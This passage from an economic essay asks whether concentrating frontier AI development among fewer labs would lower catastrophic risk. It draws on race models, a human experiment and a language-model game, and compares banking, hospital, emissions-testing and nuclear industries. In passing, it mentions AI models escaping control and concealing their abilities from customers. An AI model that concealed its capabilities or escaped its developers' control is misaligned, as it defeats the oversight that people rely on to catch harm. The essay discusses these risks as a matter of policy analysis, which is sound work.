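The lab has no reason to change its speed when the cost equals the gains:

*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

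Multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With three labs, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. With two labs, π rises to 0.6 and the hurdle falls to 0.5 + 4.5 = 5.0 percent. With four, π falls to about 0.43 and the hurdle rises to 1.0 + 9.6 = 10.6 percent.

| Labs | Hurdle (percent a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
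|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Gan states the model only for two or more labs, so the first row comes from setting *N* to 1 in the formula. A fifth lab raises the hurdle but does not speed up the race, because four labs already spend everything they can on capability research.

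In this example, the probability of catastrophe falls most when the number of labs goes from two to one. Going from four labs to three lowers it by 6 percentage points, from three to two by 22, and from two to one by 47. A merger that left two racing labs would lower the risk, but more than half of it would remain.

### What Gan assumes and what follows

Gan assumes that arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a prize and that a catastrophe anywhere ruins every lab. These assumptions imply the formula for the hurdle. They also imply that when more labs compete, they spend a larger share of their computing power on capability research, as long as the value of a month rises with the amount of research and total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs.

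The numbers are illustrative. Several, including the three companies, the 18-month race and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered them "for the sake of example." Gan then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. This makes the row for three labs an input, so only the other rows are predictions.

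Those predictions depend heavily on κ. If a head start helped half as much, the probability of catastrophe with three labs would be 49 percent, slightly below the table's figure for two labs. If it helped twice as much, the probability would be 81 percent, the same as the table's figure for four. Making the prize depend less on speed could therefore reduce the danger about as much as removing a competitor.

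The model also cannot show whether a dominant developer would devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research, because every lab in it devotes the same 5 percent. In the model, concentration helps only by allowing more time.

### What a lone lab would need

A lab with no competitors has no one to take the prize from and no one else to bear the danger, so only *r* remains in the hurdle. The lab still loses a little by waiting, but it accepts a month's delay for one thirty-third of the reduction in hazard that a lab with two rivals would require.

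This calculation assumes that nobody enters the market during the 69 months the lone lab takes. An entrant that reached the starting point two years after the lone lab and finished 18 months after that would beat the lone lab by 27 months. If the lone lab expected this, it would speed up. Against a single rival at its own level, its hurdle would rise from 0.25 to 5.0 percent.

So the lone lab has to be secure as well as alone, and the leading AI developers of 2026 are neither.

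A monopolist that could delay only briefly would not be much safer than two rival labs. Gan calculates a 47 percent probability of catastrophe if all the labs slow down together but can delay the end of the race by no more than 12 months. The probability would be the same for a lone lab under that limit, compared with 53 percent for two racing labs.

### When each new lab adds its own hazard

In the table, splitting one lab into three does not increase the total danger if all of them work at the original speed. This makes it possible to isolate the effect on incentives, but it is not very realistic for a new developer, whose models could escape control even if everyone else's were safe. Gan therefore also considers a version in which each lab's hazard stays the same however many labs there are. Setting the hazard so that three labs face the same total as before, the hurdle becomes

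3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π.

This gives a hurdle of 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three labs, the hurdle falls and each lab may do less capability research. One reason is that a lab with many rivals has a small chance of winning, so a month's head start adds little to its expected gain.

Adding labs can make the industry less safe even if each lab does less research, because more labs could cause a catastrophe. If a fourth lab joined and all four worked at the speed of the original three, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 84 percent. The labs would have to slow down considerably to offset this. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total risk rises with each additional lab.

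### Whether the prize or the shared hazard matters more

Gan's model can be used to compare the problem in the third premise, that each lab takes only part of the danger into account, with the haste described in the fourth.

With three labs, removing the reward for speed lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 12 percent. If the reward stays but each lab takes into account all the hazard from its own research, the probability falls to 33 percent. Making both changes lowers it to 6 percent. The two problems multiply each other, so the share of the reduction that comes from fixing each one depends on which is fixed first. Averaged over both orders, removing the reward for speed accounts for 65 percent of the reduction.

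The answer changes if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation for a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, again choosing κ so that three labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The hurdle is then only 1.7 percent a month, and slowing down together lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8 percent. The contest accounts for 44 percent of the reduction on average, so the third premise matters more than the fourth.

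In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk has ranged from 5 to 10 percent, although the researchers were not asked about a race at full speed. If the risk is below about 12 percent, three labs would spend more than half of their computing power on capability research even without a prize, because they are impatient and each bears only a third of the danger. No value of κ can then make them spend exactly half. If the survey estimates are right, the rush to beat rivals is not needed to explain why labs go too fast.

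### Slowing labs without reducing their number

A common rule can achieve the same result as a secure monopoly. If three labs must all use the same share of computing power for capability research, none can gain on the others by speeding up, and a rule that maximizes their combined value counts all of the danger to them. Their hurdle is *r*, the same as for a lone lab, so they take the same 69 months and face the same 6 percent probability of catastrophe. (This is not necessarily the best pace for society, since the calculation leaves out customers and harm to outsiders.)

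The rule has to limit speed as well as require safety work. If every lab must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety but can choose its own speed, the labs raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety work and a common limit on speed, it falls to 4 percent.

One lab acting alone achieves only about 27 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If it cuts its capability research to the 0.06 percent that the rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57 percent.

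When one lab slows down slightly, whether its rivals also slow down depends on the number of labs, *N*. In Gan's model, they do so when the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times as much, and with four, more than eight times. Otherwise, the rivals speed up if they can. This is another advantage of having very few labs, but only when the labs are roughly level and the slowdown is small.

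Labs in the model also choose a fixed speed for the whole race, so they cannot reward one another's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change speed as they go, but even two firms may always race under some conditions.

Gan finds that publishing all capability research immediately would also end the race, because every lab would have the same technology and none could gain a head start. Each lab's research would bring the danger and the benefit forward for everyone in the same proportion. A lab deciding whether to do more research would therefore weigh all of the danger against what would be lost by waiting, and the labs together would choose the same pace as under a common rule.

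Developers rarely publish everything they find or publish it immediately. A developer that released its findings after three months would still have a three-month head start, which improves its odds against each rival by about 25 percent when κ is 0.075. Labs could also keep their best work private, and foreign developers could use whatever the labs published. The model includes only the danger of losing control of AI, so it omits deliberate misuse of the published research. The result is useful mainly for showing that secrecy helps create the race, not as a reason to publish everything.

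### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, instead keeps the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. The firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human levels. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it succeeds. As the number of firms grows, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

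A much simpler model shows why. Suppose equal firms each spend a fraction *a* of their resources on speed. A firm's chance of being first is its share of all the spending on speed, its AI is safe with probability 1 − *a*, and it gets nothing if a rival wins or its own AI fails. Each firm then does best by setting

*a* = (*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1).

When two firms compete, they spend a third of their resources on speed. The share rises to 40 percent with three firms and 44 percent with five. Each additional firm raises that share by less than the one before, so in this example a crowded industry would have to lose most of its firms before the rest became much more careful.

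Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning is then worth 40 − 60 = −20 on average. But if a rival wins, a firm gets none of the benefit and still faces the risk of catastrophe, which is worth −60 on average. Dziuda similarly explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that firms that would suffer from a catastrophe anyway may as well try to win. This could help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions of dollars to develop it.

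The critical number also determines whether giving firms more resources makes AGI safer. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources also make AGI safer, because the firms can do more safety work, but if there are more firms, the extra resources make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities.

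This is close to the full case for concentration, and one of the best theoretical arguments for it. But the financial support could come from public funds, without giving any firm market power. And although AGI would be safer, it would arrive sooner, so governments and outside researchers would have less time to prepare.

An additional developer can make the race safer if its goals are different. UChicago Harris reports that in the model, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could lead private firms to be more cautious.

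## Whether a secure lead makes a developer more cautious

The labs in Gan's model start level, as do the firms in most of the other race models, but real developers often don't. A developer's lead is how far its technology is ahead of its nearest rival's, which market concentration doesn't measure. If two firms split the market evenly, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the same whether their models are a week apart or two years apart. But only with a two-year lead could one of them spend six months testing a model and still be sure of releasing it first.

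A merger between followers can shorten the leader's lead. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of two equal followers, who then merge, pool their computing power and cut the gap to six months. The market is more concentrated, but the leader has more reason to hurry because its lead is smaller.

In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead can make the leading team more cautious when the number of teams stays the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the formula for two teams that know each other's capability. If even a tiny advantage is certain to win, the leader's safety is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 20 to 80 percent, so the chance of a disaster falls from 80 to 20 percent. This strongly supports a secure lead, but in this version the laggard never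 builds anything, so its carelessness cannot hurt anyone.

### Subsidizing one developer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied whether a government or a supplier of computing power could make AI safer by giving one developer a lead. (This is McKay Jensen, not the economist who wrote about free cash flow.) In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

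*p* = *BX*<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup> and *s* = *AX*<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>/*p*<sup>θ</sup>.

Here *X*<sub>p</sub> and *X*<sub>s</sub> are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety, *A* and *B* measure how productive that computing power is, and α and β measure how well each kind of work scales. *p* is performance, and *s* is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so an *s* of 9 means a 90 percent chance of no disaster. The most important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

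Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If a developer quadruples its spending on both safety and performance work, its performance doubles. A 90 percent chance of safety then rises to about 93 percent if θ is 0.5, but falls to about 82 percent if θ is 2. More resources can therefore make a developer more dangerous even if it spends the same share on safety.

In this model, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a fixed prize, and a disaster harms every developer. The parameter θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. Unless θ is low, giving one developer cheaper computing power at first raises the chance of a disaster, because the added performance increases the risk more than the added safety work reduces it. But as the price of that developer's computing power approaches zero, the chance of avoiding a disaster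 approaches 100 percent. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop concentrating on performance and use its cheap computing power for safety. The rivals also have little reason to build powerful systems, and if θ is above zero, weak systems are easier to make safe.

This result requires that a disaster be costly to the developers and that the prize not grow with performance, although better AI models usually bring in more money. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result may fail if developers value advanced AI for its own sake. Firms in the model also cannot enter or leave the market, and they all know one another's capabilities. Jensen and colleagues checked the result by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, but did not prove it.

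A subsidy this large would leave the number of firms unchanged but come close to creating a monopoly. A smaller subsidy can backfire. In one set of calculations, the leader is twice as productive at performance research as its rival, and a subsidy halves one developer's price. If either developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, helping the leader is worse for safety than helping the laggard, because the wider gap pushes the laggard to cut corners. If θ is high, the reverse is true, though at the highest values shown it is best to help neither.

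In many of their calculations, subsidizing the developer that worries less about disasters is safer than subsidizing the one that worries more. If the less cautious developer falls behind, it will sacrifice more safety to keep up than its rival would.

### When the laggard takes more risk

A simple example shows how a lead can make the leader more cautious but the race more dangerous. Two developers compete for a prize, and each can skip some months of safety testing. Each month a developer skips multiplies its odds of winning by about 1.105. Skipping *t* months adds 0.005*t*² to the cumulative hazard, so each further month adds more risk than the last. A disaster at either developer ruins both, and the loser gets nothing.

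A developer keeps skipping months until the extra hazard matches the proportional gain in its chance of winning. If that chance is *P*, skipping another month raises it by about 10(1 − *P*) percent and adds 0.01*t* to the hazard, where *t* is the number of months already skipped. The developer therefore skips 10(1 − *P*) months.

| | No lead | Small lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning | 50% | 60% | 80% |
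| Months of testing the leader skips | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Months of testing the laggard skips | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Chance that the leader causes a disaster | 11.8% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| Chance that the laggard causes a disaster | 11.8% | 16.5% | 27.4% |
| Chance of a disaster at either | 22.1% | 22.9% | 28.8% |

The leader has a lot to lose and little to gain from hurrying, so it becomes much safer, while the laggard takes more risks because it will probably get nothing anyway.

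The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that losing is as bad as a disaster. If the loser instead keeps a tenth of the prize, and the leader with a large lead still has an 80 percent chance of winning, the large lead lowers the total risk from 15.4 to 13.7 percent. If the loser keeps half, the large lead lowers the risk from 2.7 to 1.3 percent. The second is that a developer can cause a disaster even if it loses. If only the winner's system is dangerous, both developers skip the same number of months as in the table, but the large lead lowers the risk from 11.8 to 7.1 percent.

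Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a similar conclusion about rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. If the rivals are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners on safety, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

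A lead is probably helpful in ordinary commercial competition, where a trailing AI company can still sell cheaper models or find a buyer. A lead is more worrying if developers believe that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will take everything, which is also when the case for concentration seems most urgent. The leader could reduce the danger by leaving the loser better off. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees to stay out of the race. But when the prize is large, this works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

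### People in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a simulated race to develop AI. The 340 people who completed the experiment played online in pairs, each taking the role of a company.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They each earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance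 of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

Even with the 90 percent maximum, a player could earn more on average by occasionally choosing Unsafe. Two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units in a nine-round game. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize at a 10 percent risk of a setback, and would earn about 99 units on average.

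From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The experimenters had planned to compare the two higher levels and found essentially no difference. They added the 10 percent treatment later, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. A player's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict Unsafe choices.

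Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned their analyses of leads in advance. After both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round. This association was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, each extra step was associated with about 19 percent higher odds of the player choosing Unsafe again. The opponent's behavior was a more reliable predictor than the lead. At an average lead, players who had just chosen Safe had about 83 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

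The study's title is therefore too strong. The game also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a lead, because players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponents, so every leader had been the more reckless player. A real developer might instead lead because it has better researchers. A player who was sure to lose faced no risk of a setback and earned more in each round by choosing Unsafe, which may be why some laggards chose it.

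The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment does not show whether people would take the same risks if a disaster harmed their opponent or strangers. Still, it gives some evidence that one competitor's carelessness can make another careless, and a lead would not necessarily prevent that.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how AI models played the same game. In the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the rates for seven AI models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

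Being in the lead had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. When its instructions described a company executive who liked taking risks, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). GPT-5.4-nano, without such instructions, chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time regardless of its position.

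It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time.

The study is useful for learning how particular models respond to particular instructions, which could matter if companies let AI systems make decisions about development. It provides very little evidence about how the companies themselves would behave. A language model in this game has no investors, safety staff or regulators, and a sentence describing its character can change its choices more than its position in the race does. I would not count the study's results as evidence for or against the case for concentration.

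### What a leader does with its lead

A leader uses up its lead by being careful. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead and spends three extra months testing each new model, while its rival's pace doesn't change. After four models, the two are level. To keep testing this carefully without falling behind, the leader would have to gain three months on its rival with every model. It could also save its lead for the models it expects to be most dangerous, but it could use that plan to justify hurrying for years, and it may misjudge when the danger will come.

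A leader may also not know that it is ahead. In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States responded with a rapid buildup. When it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. It kept building, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The United States hurried because it thought it was behind, although stockpiling missiles is not the same as racing to build something first.

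AI developers can make the same mistake, because they can see one another's released models but not the unreleased ones. Even if a strong developer is confident enough of its lead to be careful, its rivals may fear that they are further behind than they are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that secrecy also increases what a developer gains by breaking an agreement to go slowly, because the longer it can hide its best work, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

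## Evidence on competition and safety in banks, hospitals and other industries

Frontier AI has too few developers, and has had too few serious accidents, for anyone to measure how competition affects its safety. There are enough banks, hospitals, vehicle inspectors and nuclear plants for economists to compare those that face a lot of competition with those that face little. The results differ between industries, often for reasons that also matter in AI.

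### Banks and the value of a charter

A bank charter is a government license to operate as a bank. When few companies can offer banking services, a charter is valuable because its owner expects to profit from the limited competition. An insolvent bank loses its charter, so a valuable charter gives the owner a reason to be careful. Keeley (1990) argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that competition had given bank owners in the United States less reason to be careful.

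The argument depends on deposit insurance. US banks paid the same rate for it regardless of their risk, and insured depositors had little reason to leave a risky bank. A bank's owners could therefore keep the profits from risky investments while the insurer covered much of the losses.

Suppose a bank can make safe loans that earn $2 million, or risky loans that have a 60 percent chance of earning $10 million and otherwise ruin the bank, leaving the insurer to pay $30 million.

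| | Charter worth $20 million | Charter worth $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Safe loans: profit plus charter | $22 million | $7 million |
| Risky loans: average profit plus charter | $18 million | $9 million |
| What the owners choose | Safe loans | Risky loans |

The risky loans cost the insurer $12 million on average, far more than they add to the bank's profit, but the owners prefer them once competition has reduced the value of the charter.

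Deposit insurance had always rewarded gambling, but it worked well for most of its 50 years before running into major problems in the early 1980s. In a working paper, Keeley (1988) tested whether competition had caused the change by making bank charters less valuable, using data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. As charters lost value, banks made riskier investments and held less capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses first). The main doubt is whether competition was the cause, since high interest rates and a deep recession also hurt banks in the early 1980s, and a struggling bank may gamble whether or not it has new competitors.

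Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, replied that market power can make banks riskier. Keeley's argument treats risk as the bank's choice, but borrowers also choose how much risk to take, and they take more when banks charge higher interest rates.

For example, a business that borrows $100 might choose between a project that is certain to return $120 and one that returns $130 half the time and otherwise nothing. If the interest rate is 5 percent, the business keeps $15 from the safe project and an average of $12.50 from the risky one. At 15 percent, it keeps $5 from the safe project and an average of $7.50 from the risky one, so it chooses the risky project. A bank with market power may raise the rate anyway. If only one borrower in ten has a risky project to switch to, the higher rate raises the bank's expected repayments on ten such loans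 from $1,050 to about $1,093.

Boyd and de Nicoló also reviewed the evidence on competition and bank risk and called it "mixed." So the banking evidence gives some support to the idea that a firm with more future profit to lose is more careful, but it does not settle whether a concentrated market is safer. A similar problem could arise in AI if a dominant developer charged so much for its model that the companies building products on it cut their own safety checks.

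### English hospitals under two pricing systems

England's National Health Service (NHS) provides a better test because the government introduced competition between hospitals twice, under different pricing rules. Treatment was free to patients in both periods.

In the first period, which began in 1991, hospitals bargained with local health purchasers over prices. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for the next two years, and discouraged it after 1997. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, used these changes to compare hospitals with many nearby competitors to hospitals with few. They found that competition raised death rates among heart attack patients and shortened waiting times. They attribute this to hospitals cutting aspects of quality that purchasers could not see in order to improve waiting times, which purchasers could see.

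An earlier version, *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003), reports that the gap in death rates was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. This timing makes it less likely that the gap arose just because hospitals in competitive areas had sicker patients. According to the trade publication Hospital Healthcare, the harm from competition more than offset a 7 percent gain from better technology. However, *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004) used a simpler comparison of hospitals between 1995 and 1998 and found only a small effect.

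The main doubt is whether heart attack deaths reflect the quality of a whole hospital. Ambulances take heart attack patients to hospitals they did not choose, so a hospital could neglect these patients without losing business. The 2003 version acknowledges that hospitals may have improved other services enough to raise overall quality.

In the second period, a national price list gradually replaced negotiated prices. From 2006, patients who needed planned treatment could choose from at least four hospitals and look up information about each one online. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper (who also co-wrote the earlier studies) compared hospitals that had many rivals nearby with isolated hospitals, where the right to choose made little difference. Heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least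 (American Economic Association, *When hospitals compete, do patients win?*, 2016). The hospitals with more competition did not spend detectably more. The three economists valued the lives saved at about $479 million a year.

Fixed prices can explain why the results changed. A hospital that cannot cut its price has to attract patients in other ways. Suppose it receives £5,000 for an operation that costs £4,500, and is considering an improvement that costs £8,000 a year. If the improvement would attract 10 more patients a year, the hospital would gain only £5,000, so it does not make the improvement. If there are several hospitals nearby, the improvement might draw 20 patients from them and gain the hospital £10,000, which is enough to justify it.

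But if the operation costs £5,500, the hospital loses £500 on every patient it attracts, and competition gives it a reason to be less attractive. *What Do We Know About Competition and Quality in Health Care Markets?* (Gaynor, 2006) concludes that competition raises quality when regulators set prices above the cost of treating one more patient. When hospitals choose both price and quality, theory gives no clear prediction.

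Later work on the same reform casts doubt on the heart attack result. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, followed 288,279 heart attack patients and also looked at strokes and broken hips. They adjusted for the type of heart attack and allowed the effect of factors such as age on survival to change after 2006. With these adjustments, the average effect was a fall of 0.18 percentage points in heart attack deaths, too small to distinguish from zero. They found no clear effect on stroke deaths either. Deaths after hip fractures fell by 0.62 points from an average of 3.5 percent, although the margin of error reaches almost to zero.

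The reform seems to have made some planned operations worse. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, estimated that at a hospital with an average number of rivals, the reform raised emergency readmissions by 0.57 percentage points after hip replacements, from 5.72 percent, and by 0.30 points after knee replacements, from 1.9 percent. They found no change for heart bypass operations. By their rough calculations, hospitals were losing more money on hip and knee replacements than on bypasses, which fits the theory.

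US results fit the theory less well. Moscelli and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Gowrisankaran and Town, in which competition for patients in private health plans reduced deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia, while competition for patients in Medicare, the government program for older people, increased them. Because Medicare sets its prices, the theory predicts that competition for its patients would improve quality, unless Medicare paid less than the cost of treating them. Most other studies of Medicare patients that Gaynor reviewed did find higher quality in more competitive markets.

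### When customers want a lenient inspector

Patients want safe treatment, even if they cannot always recognize it, but drivers taking their cars for an emissions test mostly want to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied about 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State, where the price of a test was fixed. Most facilities also repaired cars, so a satisfied driver could bring them valuable business for years.

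Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, had an effect, though a smaller one than the competitor before it. Competition increased leniency more at new facilities than at established ones, and less at facilities whose customers were less likely to leave.

Areas with many facilities may also have cleaner cars, which could explain their higher pass rates. To check this, Bennett and colleagues used a change in the testing rules. Mechanics can easily manipulate the tailpipe test used for cars built before 1996, for instance by testing a different car. From 2004, newer cars had a computer-based test instead. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which cleaner cars would not explain. The evidence is still indirect,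 since pass rates do not show which tests were fraudulent.

This is some of the best evidence in favor of concentration. Competition weakened a protection for outsiders, and having loyal customers made facilities more willing to enforce it. The lenient newcomers also resemble the entrants in Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt's model of AI, which gain customers by being less careful than the established company.

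However, an emissions-testing facility is an inspector, so it resembles an outside evaluator of AI models more than a developer. If developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, an evaluator that failed too many models might lose business to a more lenient one. Bennett and colleagues describe a similar effect in finance, where Becker and Milbourn found that bond ratings rose and became less informative after a third rating agency entered the market. A government could avoid this by assigning evaluators to developers, however many developers there were.

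Carmakers themselves also have a motive to cheat on emissions. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared cars' emissions on the road with the strictness of the standards and the amount of competition each car faced. The research found more cheating where competition was fiercer. But less competition can also lead to more pollution. Three German manufacturers agreed to limit the size of their tanks of exhaust-cleaning fluid because the tanks took up trunk space that buyers wanted. With smaller tanks, the cars used less fluid and emitted more nitrogen oxides. If the three had been one company, it would have had the same reason to choose small tanks.

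### Nuclear plants after deregulation

For decades, regulated utilities owned all the nuclear power reactors in the United States. Their return on investment depended little on how well they ran the plants. From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices.

Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had Bier, Joosten and colleagues study the possible consequences of deregulation. Others expected the new owners to be more careful because they would want to avoid costly shutdowns, as Hausman (2011) explains in the working paper *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells $960,000 of electricity a day, so a three-week shutdown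 costs its owner about $20 million in sales.

In the published version of *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used several safety measures to compare changes at reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. After the sales, safety improved and the plants generated more electricity. In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman (2014) wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved.

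The results are good evidence against the fear that competitive electricity markets would make reactors noticeably more dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the worst accidents, which are too rare to compare between two groups of about 50 reactors. A company could get better at avoiding everyday problems without being better prepared for a meltdown.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from competition. Few utilities had owned more than one or two reactors, and the sales brought more reactors under the same owners, who could specialize in running them. Reactor ownership became more concentrated while the electricity market became more competitive, so both sides of the argument about AI could cite the result.

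Experience in other countries suggests that opening the market is not enough to make reactors more reliable. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that the effect of opening markets on reliability varied widely by country, with the clearest improvements in the United States and Canada. US plants were also more reliable than those in some countries that opened their markets earlier and more fully. Reliability is not the same as safety, but the main reason to expect competition to improve safety was that plants would try harder to avoid shutdowns.

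### What separates the cases

Four conditions explain much of the difference between these results.

| Setting | Can customers see safety? | Do they want it? | Who sets prices? | Who bears the harm? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Barely | Insured depositors have little reason to | Banks, within limits | Owners and the deposit insurer | More risk, but disputed |
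| English hospitals, 1990s | Barely | Yes | Hospitals and purchasers | Patients | More heart attack deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Yes | Government | Patients | Better for some conditions, worse for others |
| New York emissions tests | They see whether they pass | No | Government | The public | More leniency |
| US nuclear plants | Barely | They mainly buy electricity | The market, after deregulation | Owners and the public | No worse, and probably safer |

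When prices are fixed, firms compete on whatever else customers value. In English hospitals this was partly good treatment, but in New York it was a passing result, so fixed prices alone do not make competition good for safety. Firms can also have a reason to improve safety when customers do not judge it themselves. A fault that stops a reactor costs its owner money, even though customers do not choose an electricity supplier by how few faults its reactor has had.

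Competition can improve safety more when customers have better information about quality. Moscelli and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Chou, Deily and Li, which found that publishing report cards on the quality of US providers reduced deaths among sicker bypass patients in more competitive areas. The report cards let customers compare hospitals, which gave hospitals with competitors more reason to improve.

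### Where AI fits

AI customers can see some safety problems, such as wrong answers and leaked data, but they can't easily tell whether a model conceals its abilities or how it would behave in a rare emergency. Prices and benchmark scores are much easier to compare, as waiting times were in the 1990s hospital market, so developers have a similar reason to improve what customers can see and neglect the rest. Publishing comparable results from safety tests would help only to the extent that the tests measured the right things and customers cared about the results.

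Many customers want safety that protects them. But if precautions that protect outsiders make a model refuse legitimate requests, a customer may prefer a less careful model, much as a driver prefers a lenient garage. The New York study is therefore more relevant to these precautions than the hospital studies are.

Developers set their own prices, so they compete partly on price. Unlike an English hospital doing hip replacements, a developer usually profits from an extra paying customer, so it has a reason to provide any safety that attracts customers. That reason is weaker for free users, who cost a developer money unless they later subscribe or bring in advertising revenue.

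AI developers, like reactor owners, bear part of the harm from safety failures. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 works out to about $185 million a day, so it would lose a lot of money if a safety failure forced it to take its models offline. But unlike an unsafe reactor, which often has to shut down, an unsafe AI model can keep earning money while it harms people who are not customers. To create the same incentive in AI, someone would need the power to detect the problem and order the model offline.

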